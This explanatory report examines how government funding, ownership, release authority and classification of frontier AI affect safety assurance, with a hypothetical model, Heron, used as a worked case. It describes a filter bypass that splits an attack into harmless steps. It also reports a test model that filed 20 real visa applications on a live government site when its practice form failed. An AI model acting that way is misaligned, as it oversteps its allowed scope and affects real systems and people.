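# Government Funding and Control of Frontier AI: Effects on Safety Assurance

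## What are government control and safety assurance?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models, and governments have sought more say over them as they have become important for hacking, intelligence and war. Safety assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some people expect that a state which funds or runs AI development will make civilian AI safer and hold down its costs. Others expect such a state to concentrate power, shut out scrutiny and hide failures.

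### Four separate powers

"Government control" can mean that a government pays for development, owns the developer, holds release authority (the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available), or restricts who may see the work, usually by classifying it. A government can do any one of these without the others, so "nationalization" is a poor word for the subject. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in The Cairo Review, also criticizes the term and argues that the harder questions are who has custody of a model, who may use it and who decides on its release.

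The Swiss language model Apertus has the state behind it and no secrecy. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on the centre's own machine, and in July 2026, as CSCS (2026) announced, they released version 1.5 under a license that allows anyone to use it. EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* had promised open code and open model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model, so after publication nobody can really call it back, the Swiss state included. (Its makers say they are not trying to compete with frontier models.)

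Government testers can privately examine a model that a company funds and owns. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI since autumn 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, signed agreements to do this with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations so far, including some of advanced models that the public has never used. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, gives the government no power to require a license before release.

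A government can also have power over a model's release without other forms of control. In mid-2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model Anthropic built and owned. According to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the decision, and it remained unclear afterwards who had the authority to make it.

### How safety assurance works

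Engineers in dangerous industries use a standard tool called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

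*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an argument, the evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome. "We ran the best available tests" describes a process and "the design meets the standard" describes a product, so neither is a claim that the system is safe enough.

Suppose a company wants to offer a model called Heron through a public chat service, and claims that a person with no hacking skills cannot use Heron through that service to break into a corporate network. Heron can write attack code, so the company's argument depends on a filter that refuses such requests, and on users being unable to get round the filter because the weights stay on the company's own servers. As evidence, the company has an audit of the servers and a test in which its staff sent 2,000 attack requests, some plain and some disguised, and got no working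 code.

The 2,000 requests prove little unless someone explains why they resemble what real users would try, and that explanation is the argument. An independent evaluator, who neither builds Heron nor gains from its release, then writes new requests and looks for flaws in both the filter and the argument.

Suppose an engineer now finds that the filter lets an attack through if she splits it into small, harmless-looking steps, and Heron then breaks into a practice network in 12 of 40 attempts. The claim fails, so the old safety case no longer holds. The company can repair the filter and test again, narrow the scope to customers it has vetted, or hold Heron back.

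Feakins and colleagues think that much current work on AI safety cases gets this wrong. In one published template, they found evidence placed directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. They also object that AI developers concentrate on release. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and not crashing in testing is only one part of the case. When a safety case is written at the end to confirm a decision already made, the field calls it "paper safety".

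Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has gone further and argued that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should just collect evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is where developers collect that evidence, from the start of development until the system is switched off. That seems right, but it depends on people being willing to write down bad news early, which no document format can guarantee.

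The paper also notes that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate, and that the phrase "national security safety case" will probably surprise them. For Heron, security means keeping thieves away from its weights, and safety means showing that it will not harm people in ordinary use. The distinction matters a good deal for governments because a government may be very good at guarding a system and still have no particular skill at showing that it is safe.

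### How a test result becomes classified

Classified information is information that the state restricts by law to people it has approved. The American rules rest largely on *Executive Order 13526* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), which President Obama signed that December. For example, suppose the engineer who got past Heron's filter works for a contractor and ran her test for a federal agency.

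She cannot classify anything herself, because only officials with written authority can do that. If she believes her result needs classifying, she must protect it as though it were already classified and promptly send it to the agency responsible for the subject, which has 30 days to decide.

The official who decides must first establish that the government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had it produced. Her result qualifies because she was working for an agency. A company's private test of its own product generally would not, however alarming the result. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security. Finally, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

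The official then chooses a level: Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if it would cause serious damage, or Top Secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage". If there is significant doubt about the level, the official chooses the lower one, and if there is significant doubt about whether to classify the result at all, the official leaves it unclassified. The official also sets a date for the secrecy to end, normally within ten years, though it can be up to 25.

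After that, anyone who wants to read the result needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. A security clearance is the state's approval of a person after a background check. Under the order, a need-to-know is a finding by the executive branch that the person requires this particular information to carry out or assist a lawful government function. A cleared professor of computer security who only wants to check the engineer's work does not meet that condition.

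The engineer's result, though, includes both the trick of splitting up an attack, which would help a criminal, and the figure of 12 in 40, which would help anyone deciding whether to trust Heron. Officials are supposed to put a small secret part into a classified addendum whenever practicable and leave the rest open, so in principle the public could have the figure without the trick. That depends on what officials find practicable, and they may also classify a collection of harmless facts that together reveal something sensitive.

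The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. Anyone with authorized access who suspects this has happened can challenge the decision. Challengers are promised no retribution and can appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders cannot use this procedure, but they can ask for a declassification review. The agency may refuse to confirm that a record exists if its existence is secret.

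Presidents made all of these rules, and a President can rewrite them. How far Congress could stop him has long been disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) describes a view that the President has complete authority over classified information, and gives reasons to doubt it.

### Soft nationalization

A government can gain more influence over AI companies without buying them. In 2024 Cheng and Katzke used the term soft nationalization for a gradual increase in state control over AI companies that remain privately owned. They were responding to people such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had predicted a single government-led "Manhattan Project" for AI. They thought a full takeover was unlikely in the United States because the companies are enormous, their AI labs are closely tied to the rest of their business, and American policymakers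 tend to believe in private competition. But mainly they thought a takeover was unnecessary, because the government could achieve its aims by adopting one policy after another.

They list thirteen sets of levers, each ranging from light to heavy control. Oversight can range from reports to officials stationed permanently inside a company, as nuclear regulators station inspectors at reactors. Influence over management can range from advisers to executives chosen by the government, as at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. A state can ask to be told about large training runs, require its approval for them, or ban them. It can require clearances for key researchers and classify their findings. It can also take a small stake in a company, a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions, a majority holding, as with General Motors in 2009, or full ownership.

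Readers objected that the light end of this range is just regulation, since most industries file reports and many sell to the government without being considered half-nationalized. Cheng and Katzke accepted this. A more serious objection was that a government frightened enough of superintelligent AI would get around the legal and financial obstacles, so those obstacles are weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis. Cheng and Katzke replied that politicians move slowly and would try several other measures first.

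Events since then look more like what they described than like a sudden takeover. The Cairo Review describes an American path that starts with reporting and testing to give the government visibility, moves to conditions on access and release, and then to classified development and military dependence, with seizure reserved for an emergency. Because almost any sequence of measures would fit a range this wide, it works better as a list of what a government could do than as a forecast.

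### One failed test under four arrangements

Heron's failed test can show what difference the arrangement makes. The table gives a typical version of each; real contracts and laws will vary.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns Heron | Who decides on release | Who can restrict the test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Investors and customers | The company | The company, within the law | The company, through its contracts |
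| Private with state testing | Investors and customers | The company | The company, perhaps after talks with officials | The company for its own tests, the state for the tests it runs |
| State contractor | A government agency | Depends on the contract | The agency, for what it has ordered | The state, for work done on its behalf |
| Classified state project | The state | The state | The state | The state |

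In the private company, the engineer tells her manager, and the result may reach whoever approves the release. Outsiders may hear nothing. California and EU law now impose some duties, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes risk processes under both, which cover the models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. But the engineer's company can't keep the hole secret indefinitely, because once Heron is on sale, customers, academics and competitors can find the same trick and publish it.

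State testing lets more people with no financial interest in Heron examine it. If CAISI's testers find the hole, experts from across the government may see the result, which is an improvement on the private arrangement. But the result belongs to the government, so officials can classify it, and the June 2026 order in the Federal Register provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The company that has to repair the filter may therefore not learn exactly what is wrong with it. Something like this reportedly happened with Fable 5. Anthropic said the government believed it knew of a way around the model's safeguards, and the government supplied no specifics.

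Plenty of government work is unclassified, so a state contract doesn't by itself make a result secret. If the agency classifies the result, though, the engineer can no longer discuss it with colleagues who lack a clearance, who may include much of the company's safety team and some of its directors. If she does, she risks suspension or the loss of her own access. The agency sees everything, but it is also the customer, and it ordered Heron because it wants to use it.

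A classified state project can restrict information even further. Six senior officials, including the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, can set up a special access program, which limits access more strictly than the classification level alone and deliberately keeps the number of readers small. Even at the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, access may be limited to the director and one other employee, or in extreme cases to the director alone. The engineer reports the result up a short chain to people who are responsible for the program's success. No customer or academic can rediscover the hole, because none of them has access to Heron. If the technology is later used in civilian products, the record of the failed test does not have to be passed on with it.

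### The two rival claims

Supporters of government control argue that it would better protect Heron from theft. A foreign intelligence service that copied Heron's weights could run the model without its filter, and a government can vet staff, guard buildings and prosecute leaks in ways no company can match. Delay is also expensive for a company with investors and competitors, whereas an agency with a secure budget can hold Heron back until the filter works and fund tests that will never make money. Finally, most of the people who would suffer from an attack carried out with Heron's help are not Heron's customers, so the company has weak reasons to consider their losses, while a government has to answer to them. On this view, the engineer's trick should be shared with people who can fix the flaw and kept from people who would exploit it.

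Opponents can accept most of this and still object that a safety case is only as good as the attempts to find flaws in it, and that secrecy leaves fewer people able to look for them. A state that funds and owns Heron, decides on its release and classifies its tests is its customer, builder and judge. Government officials have reasons to want a failed test kept quiet, such as a deadline, a foreign rival or concern about reputation. The rules forbid them to classify a mistake in order to hide it, but the people best placed to catch them are those they have given access. The state's patience and public purpose may be real, but outsiders would have no way to tell.

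Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether cleared insiders, who have more access and better information, do in fact catch the failures that outsiders would have caught.

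## How far do governments already fund and direct frontier AI?

As of late 2026, private companies own the leading American AI models, and private investors and customers pay for most of their development. Governments take part mainly as shareholders and customers. US officials have also begun directing the companies, with little legal authority to do so. China's government has far more legal authority but still leaves its best laboratories privately owned.

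### Shares and investments

The US government owns about 10 percent of Intel, a chipmaker that matters a great deal to AI, but this stake gives officials no say over anyone's AI models. The government took the stake in 2025 for $8.9 billion, and President Trump reportedly said in May 2026 that he should have negotiated for more, according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*. His second administration has invested in around ten companies, several of them in critical minerals, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI proposes a 5% stake to the US Government*.

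OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025. He would like a public fund to hold 5 percent of each of the big American AI companies and perhaps pay dividends to citizens, as Alaska does with its oil money. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* reported in June that no terms had been settled. In July the government had neither confirmed nor denied the talks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*. Congress would probably have to approve a deal, according to the Financial Times.

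In early June, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the companies he named. Anthropic stayed out of the share proposal and has instead suggested a "digital dividend", which would tax AI companies to fund payments to Americans without giving the government a stake.

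Intel received cash for its shares, whereas OpenAI would donate its own. The government could therefore own part of OpenAI without funding any of its work. A passive fund would have no authority over when OpenAI releases a model, but it would give the government a reason to want the company to do well.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks small public stakes in AI companies could be worthwhile if they stay passive. He would put them in a separate fund, away from any ministry that buys or regulates AI, and cap or suspend the voting rights. Companies might agree because a small slice of equity could cost them less than a public backlash or a forced breakup. He also worries that such a stake could turn into a bailout for a developer that never makes a profit. One of his conditions, which bears directly on safety assurance, is that a state supplying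 money or computing power should be able to have safety documents held in escrow by a third party.

Kalash also cites reports that India's government could take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian developer, in return for public support. The IndiaAI Mission gives domestic companies funding and access to computers. Kalash thinks the size of the stake matters less than the principle that a government may start asking for part of a company when it lends the company its computers.

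The states with large, documented investments in American frontier companies are foreign. MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm whose founding partners include the sovereign fund Mubadala, has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX co-led funding rounds of $30 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on its holding.

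Singapore's sovereign fund GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic. Chong, in *'IPO and beyond'*, values its stake at about $15 billion at the offer price, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, so GIC owns roughly 1 percent. An ordinary shareholding of that size brings a vote at shareholder meetings but no say over when the company releases a model.

### Models and machines that states build themselves

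Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest case of a state-funded, fully open language model. The first version, released in September 2025, came in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, or weights. Its makers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They published the weights, the code, intermediate versions of the model, and methods for rebuilding the training data. The program behind it, the Swiss AI Initiative, received about 20 million Swiss francs from the body that funds the federal universities, plus more than 10 million hours of processor time on the national supercomputer.

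A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train such a model is six operations per parameter per token. For the larger Apertus, that gives:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The Swiss model Apertus was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a frontier model released two months before Apertus. By that estimate, Apertus took about one eightieth as much computation.

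Outsiders can check how the Swiss built Apertus to a degree that no frontier company permits for its own models. But Apertus is too far behind the frontier to do most of the things that alarm governments, so its good record is weak evidence of how a state would handle a dangerous model.

Trump launched the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The department, which runs 17 national laboratories, must build a platform that connects their supercomputers to decades of federal scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and direct automated laboratories. The order gave the department 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

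The order provided no money and made the work depend on congressional appropriations. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in investments, and agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. That sum is about a quarter of one percent of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, though the comparison somewhat understates the government's resources, since the department's laboratories already owned some of the fastest supercomputers in the world. Under the Genesis Mission, the government supplies data, machines and scientific problems, and relies on the companies for frontier AI rather than trying to build a rival to their general-purpose models. This makes it a poor example of a Manhattan Project for AI, even though the order compares it to the Manhattan Project.

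### The government as a customer

The US government gets frontier AI mostly by buying it. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Cairo Review notes that Anthropic had already brought its Claude models into classified environments by early 2026, when the company and the Pentagon fell out over Anthropic's limits on military use. At the end of February OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. By June there were reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

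Secrecy here covers how the government uses a model. The company still trains the model with private money, owns the weights, and can sell the same or a similar model to the public. So the officials who see how a model behaves in secret work and the engineers who decide on its public release may be different people with different information.

The Cairo Review expects that if these models become central to cyber operations or targeting, the state will demand more than a customer's rights for its military, including guaranteed access and the power to override the supplier. This is plausible, but the Pentagon has deliberately bought from several companies, so it can switch suppliers and has less need to take one over.

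### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of any kind.) The companies promised four layers of control, which The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This includes watching for models that break into computer systems.
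2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from both and makes sure the company acts on them.

This is how banks and listed companies already manage risk, and a good auditor could catch many problems. But under the accord, the auditor's job is to check whether the controls work as intended. At the company that makes Heron, the imaginary model with the leaky filter, an auditor could confirm that staff test the filter every week and log each failure. The accord doesn't require anyone to show that Heron is safe enough to release, which is the claim a safety case has to support.

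The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, and the signers left open what an auditor must test. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the text allows for its steps to be codified later.

The companies agreed to some deadlines when they met officials on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they will set minimum standards for their internal controls and "aim" to have the board committee meet. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company must have minimum standards to audit.

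### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

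The Force has 120 days to report, until about February 1, 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation among the report's subjects. The White House had not released detailed information about the Force, so outsiders know its charter mainly through the press. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, summarized in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the charter asks the Force to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", which would mean making better use of powers the government already has.

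Clayton has described the job in two different ways. He told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Two weeks after his appointment, he said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", a remark MeriTalk quoted in its headline, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). One person can hold both views, but they conflict when a safety problem threatens to delay a launch.

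An early case came within days, when Anthropic disclosed in October that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, and when that form failed to load, it found the real one. Hoefer (2026) describes the response in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The Force announced that developers "must immediately disclose" such incidents, and it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among its leaders, in charge of designing the process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

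So officials had told companies they must report while the Force was still considering whether to recommend a law requiring it. The federal government has less formal power to require reporting than it had a few years ago. President Biden's 2023 order used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models hand over safety-test results, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

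Companies often comply with government requests anyway. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the wider launch of a model because the administration asked it to, and several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access to every major model. Companies that hope for government contracts and help with chips and electricity have good reasons to agree. That gives officials real influence over releases, but the public can't easily see when they have used it or what evidence they had.

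The Justice Department has added a similarly named body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, which is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, November 2026). Its remit is closer to security than to showing that a model is safe.

### How China steers its laboratories

Unlike American officials, China's government has legal control over AI releases. Under interim rules on generative AI from August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

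A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests the company's model must pass. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". It then puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of another set that it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

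The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so a laboratory that trains a model and uses it only internally does not have to file. Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot might write, such as banned political content, discrimination or private information, rather than whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. China therefore has strong authority over releases but uses it mostly to regulate content, not to address the dangers that worry people about frontier AI.

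Officials can influence companies more gently through access to computing power. Advanced chips are scarce in China, and the state can steer computing capacity toward companies it favors. Some local governments also give out vouchers for computing time. In national plans such as "AI Plus", the state calls for using AI broadly across industry, public services and science. Companies that follow these plans can expect help getting computing power and customers, so officials seldom need to give them orders.

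The Chinese state also owns a few very small stakes with unusual rights, and the terms of a stake matter more for control than its size or price. Since 2021 a state-backed fund has held 1 percent of a major Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind the chatbot Doubao, along with one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board. GIC owns about the same percentage of Anthropic, a stake worth $15 billion, but is not publicly known to have any comparable right.

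An essay in The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize a laboratory and would probably damage one by trying. The best Chinese companies depend on elite engineers who have other options, contact with researchers and developers abroad, and enough freedom to try things quickly. Under state ownership, some of those engineers might leave, and the rest might spend more time reporting to officials. The laboratory could then fall behind even with priority access to the state's computers. The essay cites as evidence Chinese policy documents that stress pay, movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private business.

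Those documents are decent evidence that officials worry about losing talent. They can't show how many people would leave, because no government has yet seized a frontier laboratory. Beijing can also make leaving harder. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. But keeping researchers in the country doesn't make them work quickly or well, so the argument about speed seems stronger than the one about departures.

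### Which powers states hold now

States can already invest in frontier companies, buy their models, test them with the companies' agreement and classify what government testers find. China can refuse a public chatbot permission to launch. The US government can restrict a model's export, as it did briefly with Anthropic's Fable 5, and it can ask a company to delay a release and usually expect it to agree. It reportedly owns no share of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, and it has no general power to license frontier models before release. No government is known to have built a frontier model.

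In November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released a list of proposals that includes some of the missing powers. His expert panel recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and that independent audits become mandatory. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the panel would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The panel also wants the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, which now choose their own. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The legislature would have to pass these proposals.

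Congress could give the federal government similar powers, and the November elections made that somewhat more likely. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks some measures, possibly including mandatory incident reports and shutdown powers, could win large majorities in both parties. But Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and Wiblin expects a broad AI bill could reach those numbers only if it were made much weaker.

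## Would a single government project be more cautious than competing companies?

The argument that it would be has four steps:

1. Companies race to build the most capable AI first.
2. Racing companies cut safety work, because time spent on it is time given to a competitor.
3. A single government project would end the race at home.
4. The project could then afford to stop when something looked dangerous, and it would.

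The last step makes two claims. A project that can afford to stop must also want to.

### Two calls for a Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American laboratories would more or less voluntarily merge into a national effort to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay privately owned and work as defense contractors, like Boeing.

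Aschenbrenner's case for a government project is partly about the theft of model weights, but he also thinks competition could push every company to rush through the most dangerous period, when AI systems are rapidly improving AI. If the United States had a lead over China, it might want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, and rival companies would have to coordinate to do that. He imagines officials with ambiguous safety measurements deciding whether to delay a training run by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks leaving it to startups would be worse.

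Aschenbrenner's political predictions have done badly so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of them, found that by May 2026 the AI labs had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, though some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, wanted a government program for a different reason. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as people at every mental task. Congress would fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its top priority rating. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

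The recommendation contains no safety test and no condition for stopping, so a project that followed it would have little reason to be cautious. Since the money would go to several companies, the project might not even end the domestic race. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* objected that the commission had called for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

### A model of the race

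*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the first two steps of the argument into a small mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

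A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means skill matters much more than skimping on safety.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. (That sounds odd, but a laboratory may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is.) Both teams choose the same safety level, so each has an even chance of winning. One team then considers cutting its safety by a percentage point:

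- Its chance of winning rises by about one point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, or simply *s* here, so it gains 0.01 × *s*.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one point more likely. That costs it 0.01 × ½ = 0.005.

A team gains by cutting safety whenever *s* is above 0.5, so both teams keep cutting until *s* = 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing its own safety level alone. Half of these races end in disaster, and each team's expected value is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept full safety.

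For any number of teams that know nothing about capabilities, the result is:

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
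|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. The three researchers were surprised to find that the risk rises when teams know more about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team takes only as much care as its lead over the second allows, so the risk is higher when the race is close.

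More teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five, because one of the five is nearly always strong enough to win without cutting corners on safety.

A lone team in this model has no rivals, so it chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. This result doesn't prove the case for a single project, because the model assumes that the only drawback of precautions is losing ground to rivals. A real project also has a budget, a deadline and a boss who promised results, and it may not know how to make its AI safe at any speed. The model is a good account of why competitors cut corners, but it is almost no help in understanding an organization without competitors.

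### When the competitors are states

An American government project would still have a competitor in China. Suppose five American companies and one Chinese company are racing with an enmity of one third, and are then replaced by two state projects with an enmity of 1. If nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on enmity times the number of teams (*e* × *n*), which is 2 in both races. With *µ* = 1, the chance of disaster therefore stays at 50 percent. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the chance rises from 60 to 67 percent.

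These enmity figures are invented, and the model can't represent companies that dislike each other mildly and a foreign rival intensely. But a government may believe that losing the race would mean losing the country, whereas a company would lose customers and perhaps its independence. So it is plausible that the two remaining competitors would accept bigger risks than the six they replaced.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, also gives reasons to doubt that a single project would be more cautious. Forethought agrees that one project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps by less than it seems, because teams inside the project could compete with each other and regulation could slow companies that remain separate. A merger would also remove competitors' reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety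 research that makes them look responsible.

According to its analysis of the race with China, pooling America's chips could speed up American development and widen the country's lead. That lead might give it time to pause just before superintelligence, when a pause would be most useful. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a large bureaucracy might waste America's. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it harder to pause at that point, even with a bigger lead.

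Forethought guesses, with very little confidence, that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Supporters of a single project can cite the reasons Forethought gives for why it might be wrong: good regulation may never arrive, China may lack the chips to respond, or the merged project may be surprisingly efficient.

The argument that the government won't regulate companies adequately looks stronger in late 2026 than it did in 2024, since the US government has produced a voluntary accord but no binding rules. But supporters of a single government project who rely on this argument have to explain why a government unwilling to restrain companies would be cautious with its own project. Forethought thinks that for either arrangement to go well, much depends on the same government doing its job well.

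### Why a state might build anyway

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a simple example of a state that sees the danger and goes ahead. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards any Chinese superintelligence, controlled or not, as just as disastrous as losing control of its own. A government that cares above all about its own survival takes the smaller risk and builds, and it would do so even without private competitors, because removing them would not change either probability.

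They don't think states are stuck with this choice. The usual argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other military. They reply that, if so, rivals have reason to attack the project before it finishes, and losing control of the superintelligence would be catastrophic for the winner too. They also argue that the winner's own democracy might not survive. Two governments that understood this would both prefer that nobody build it, and each would race only out of fear that the other was racing.

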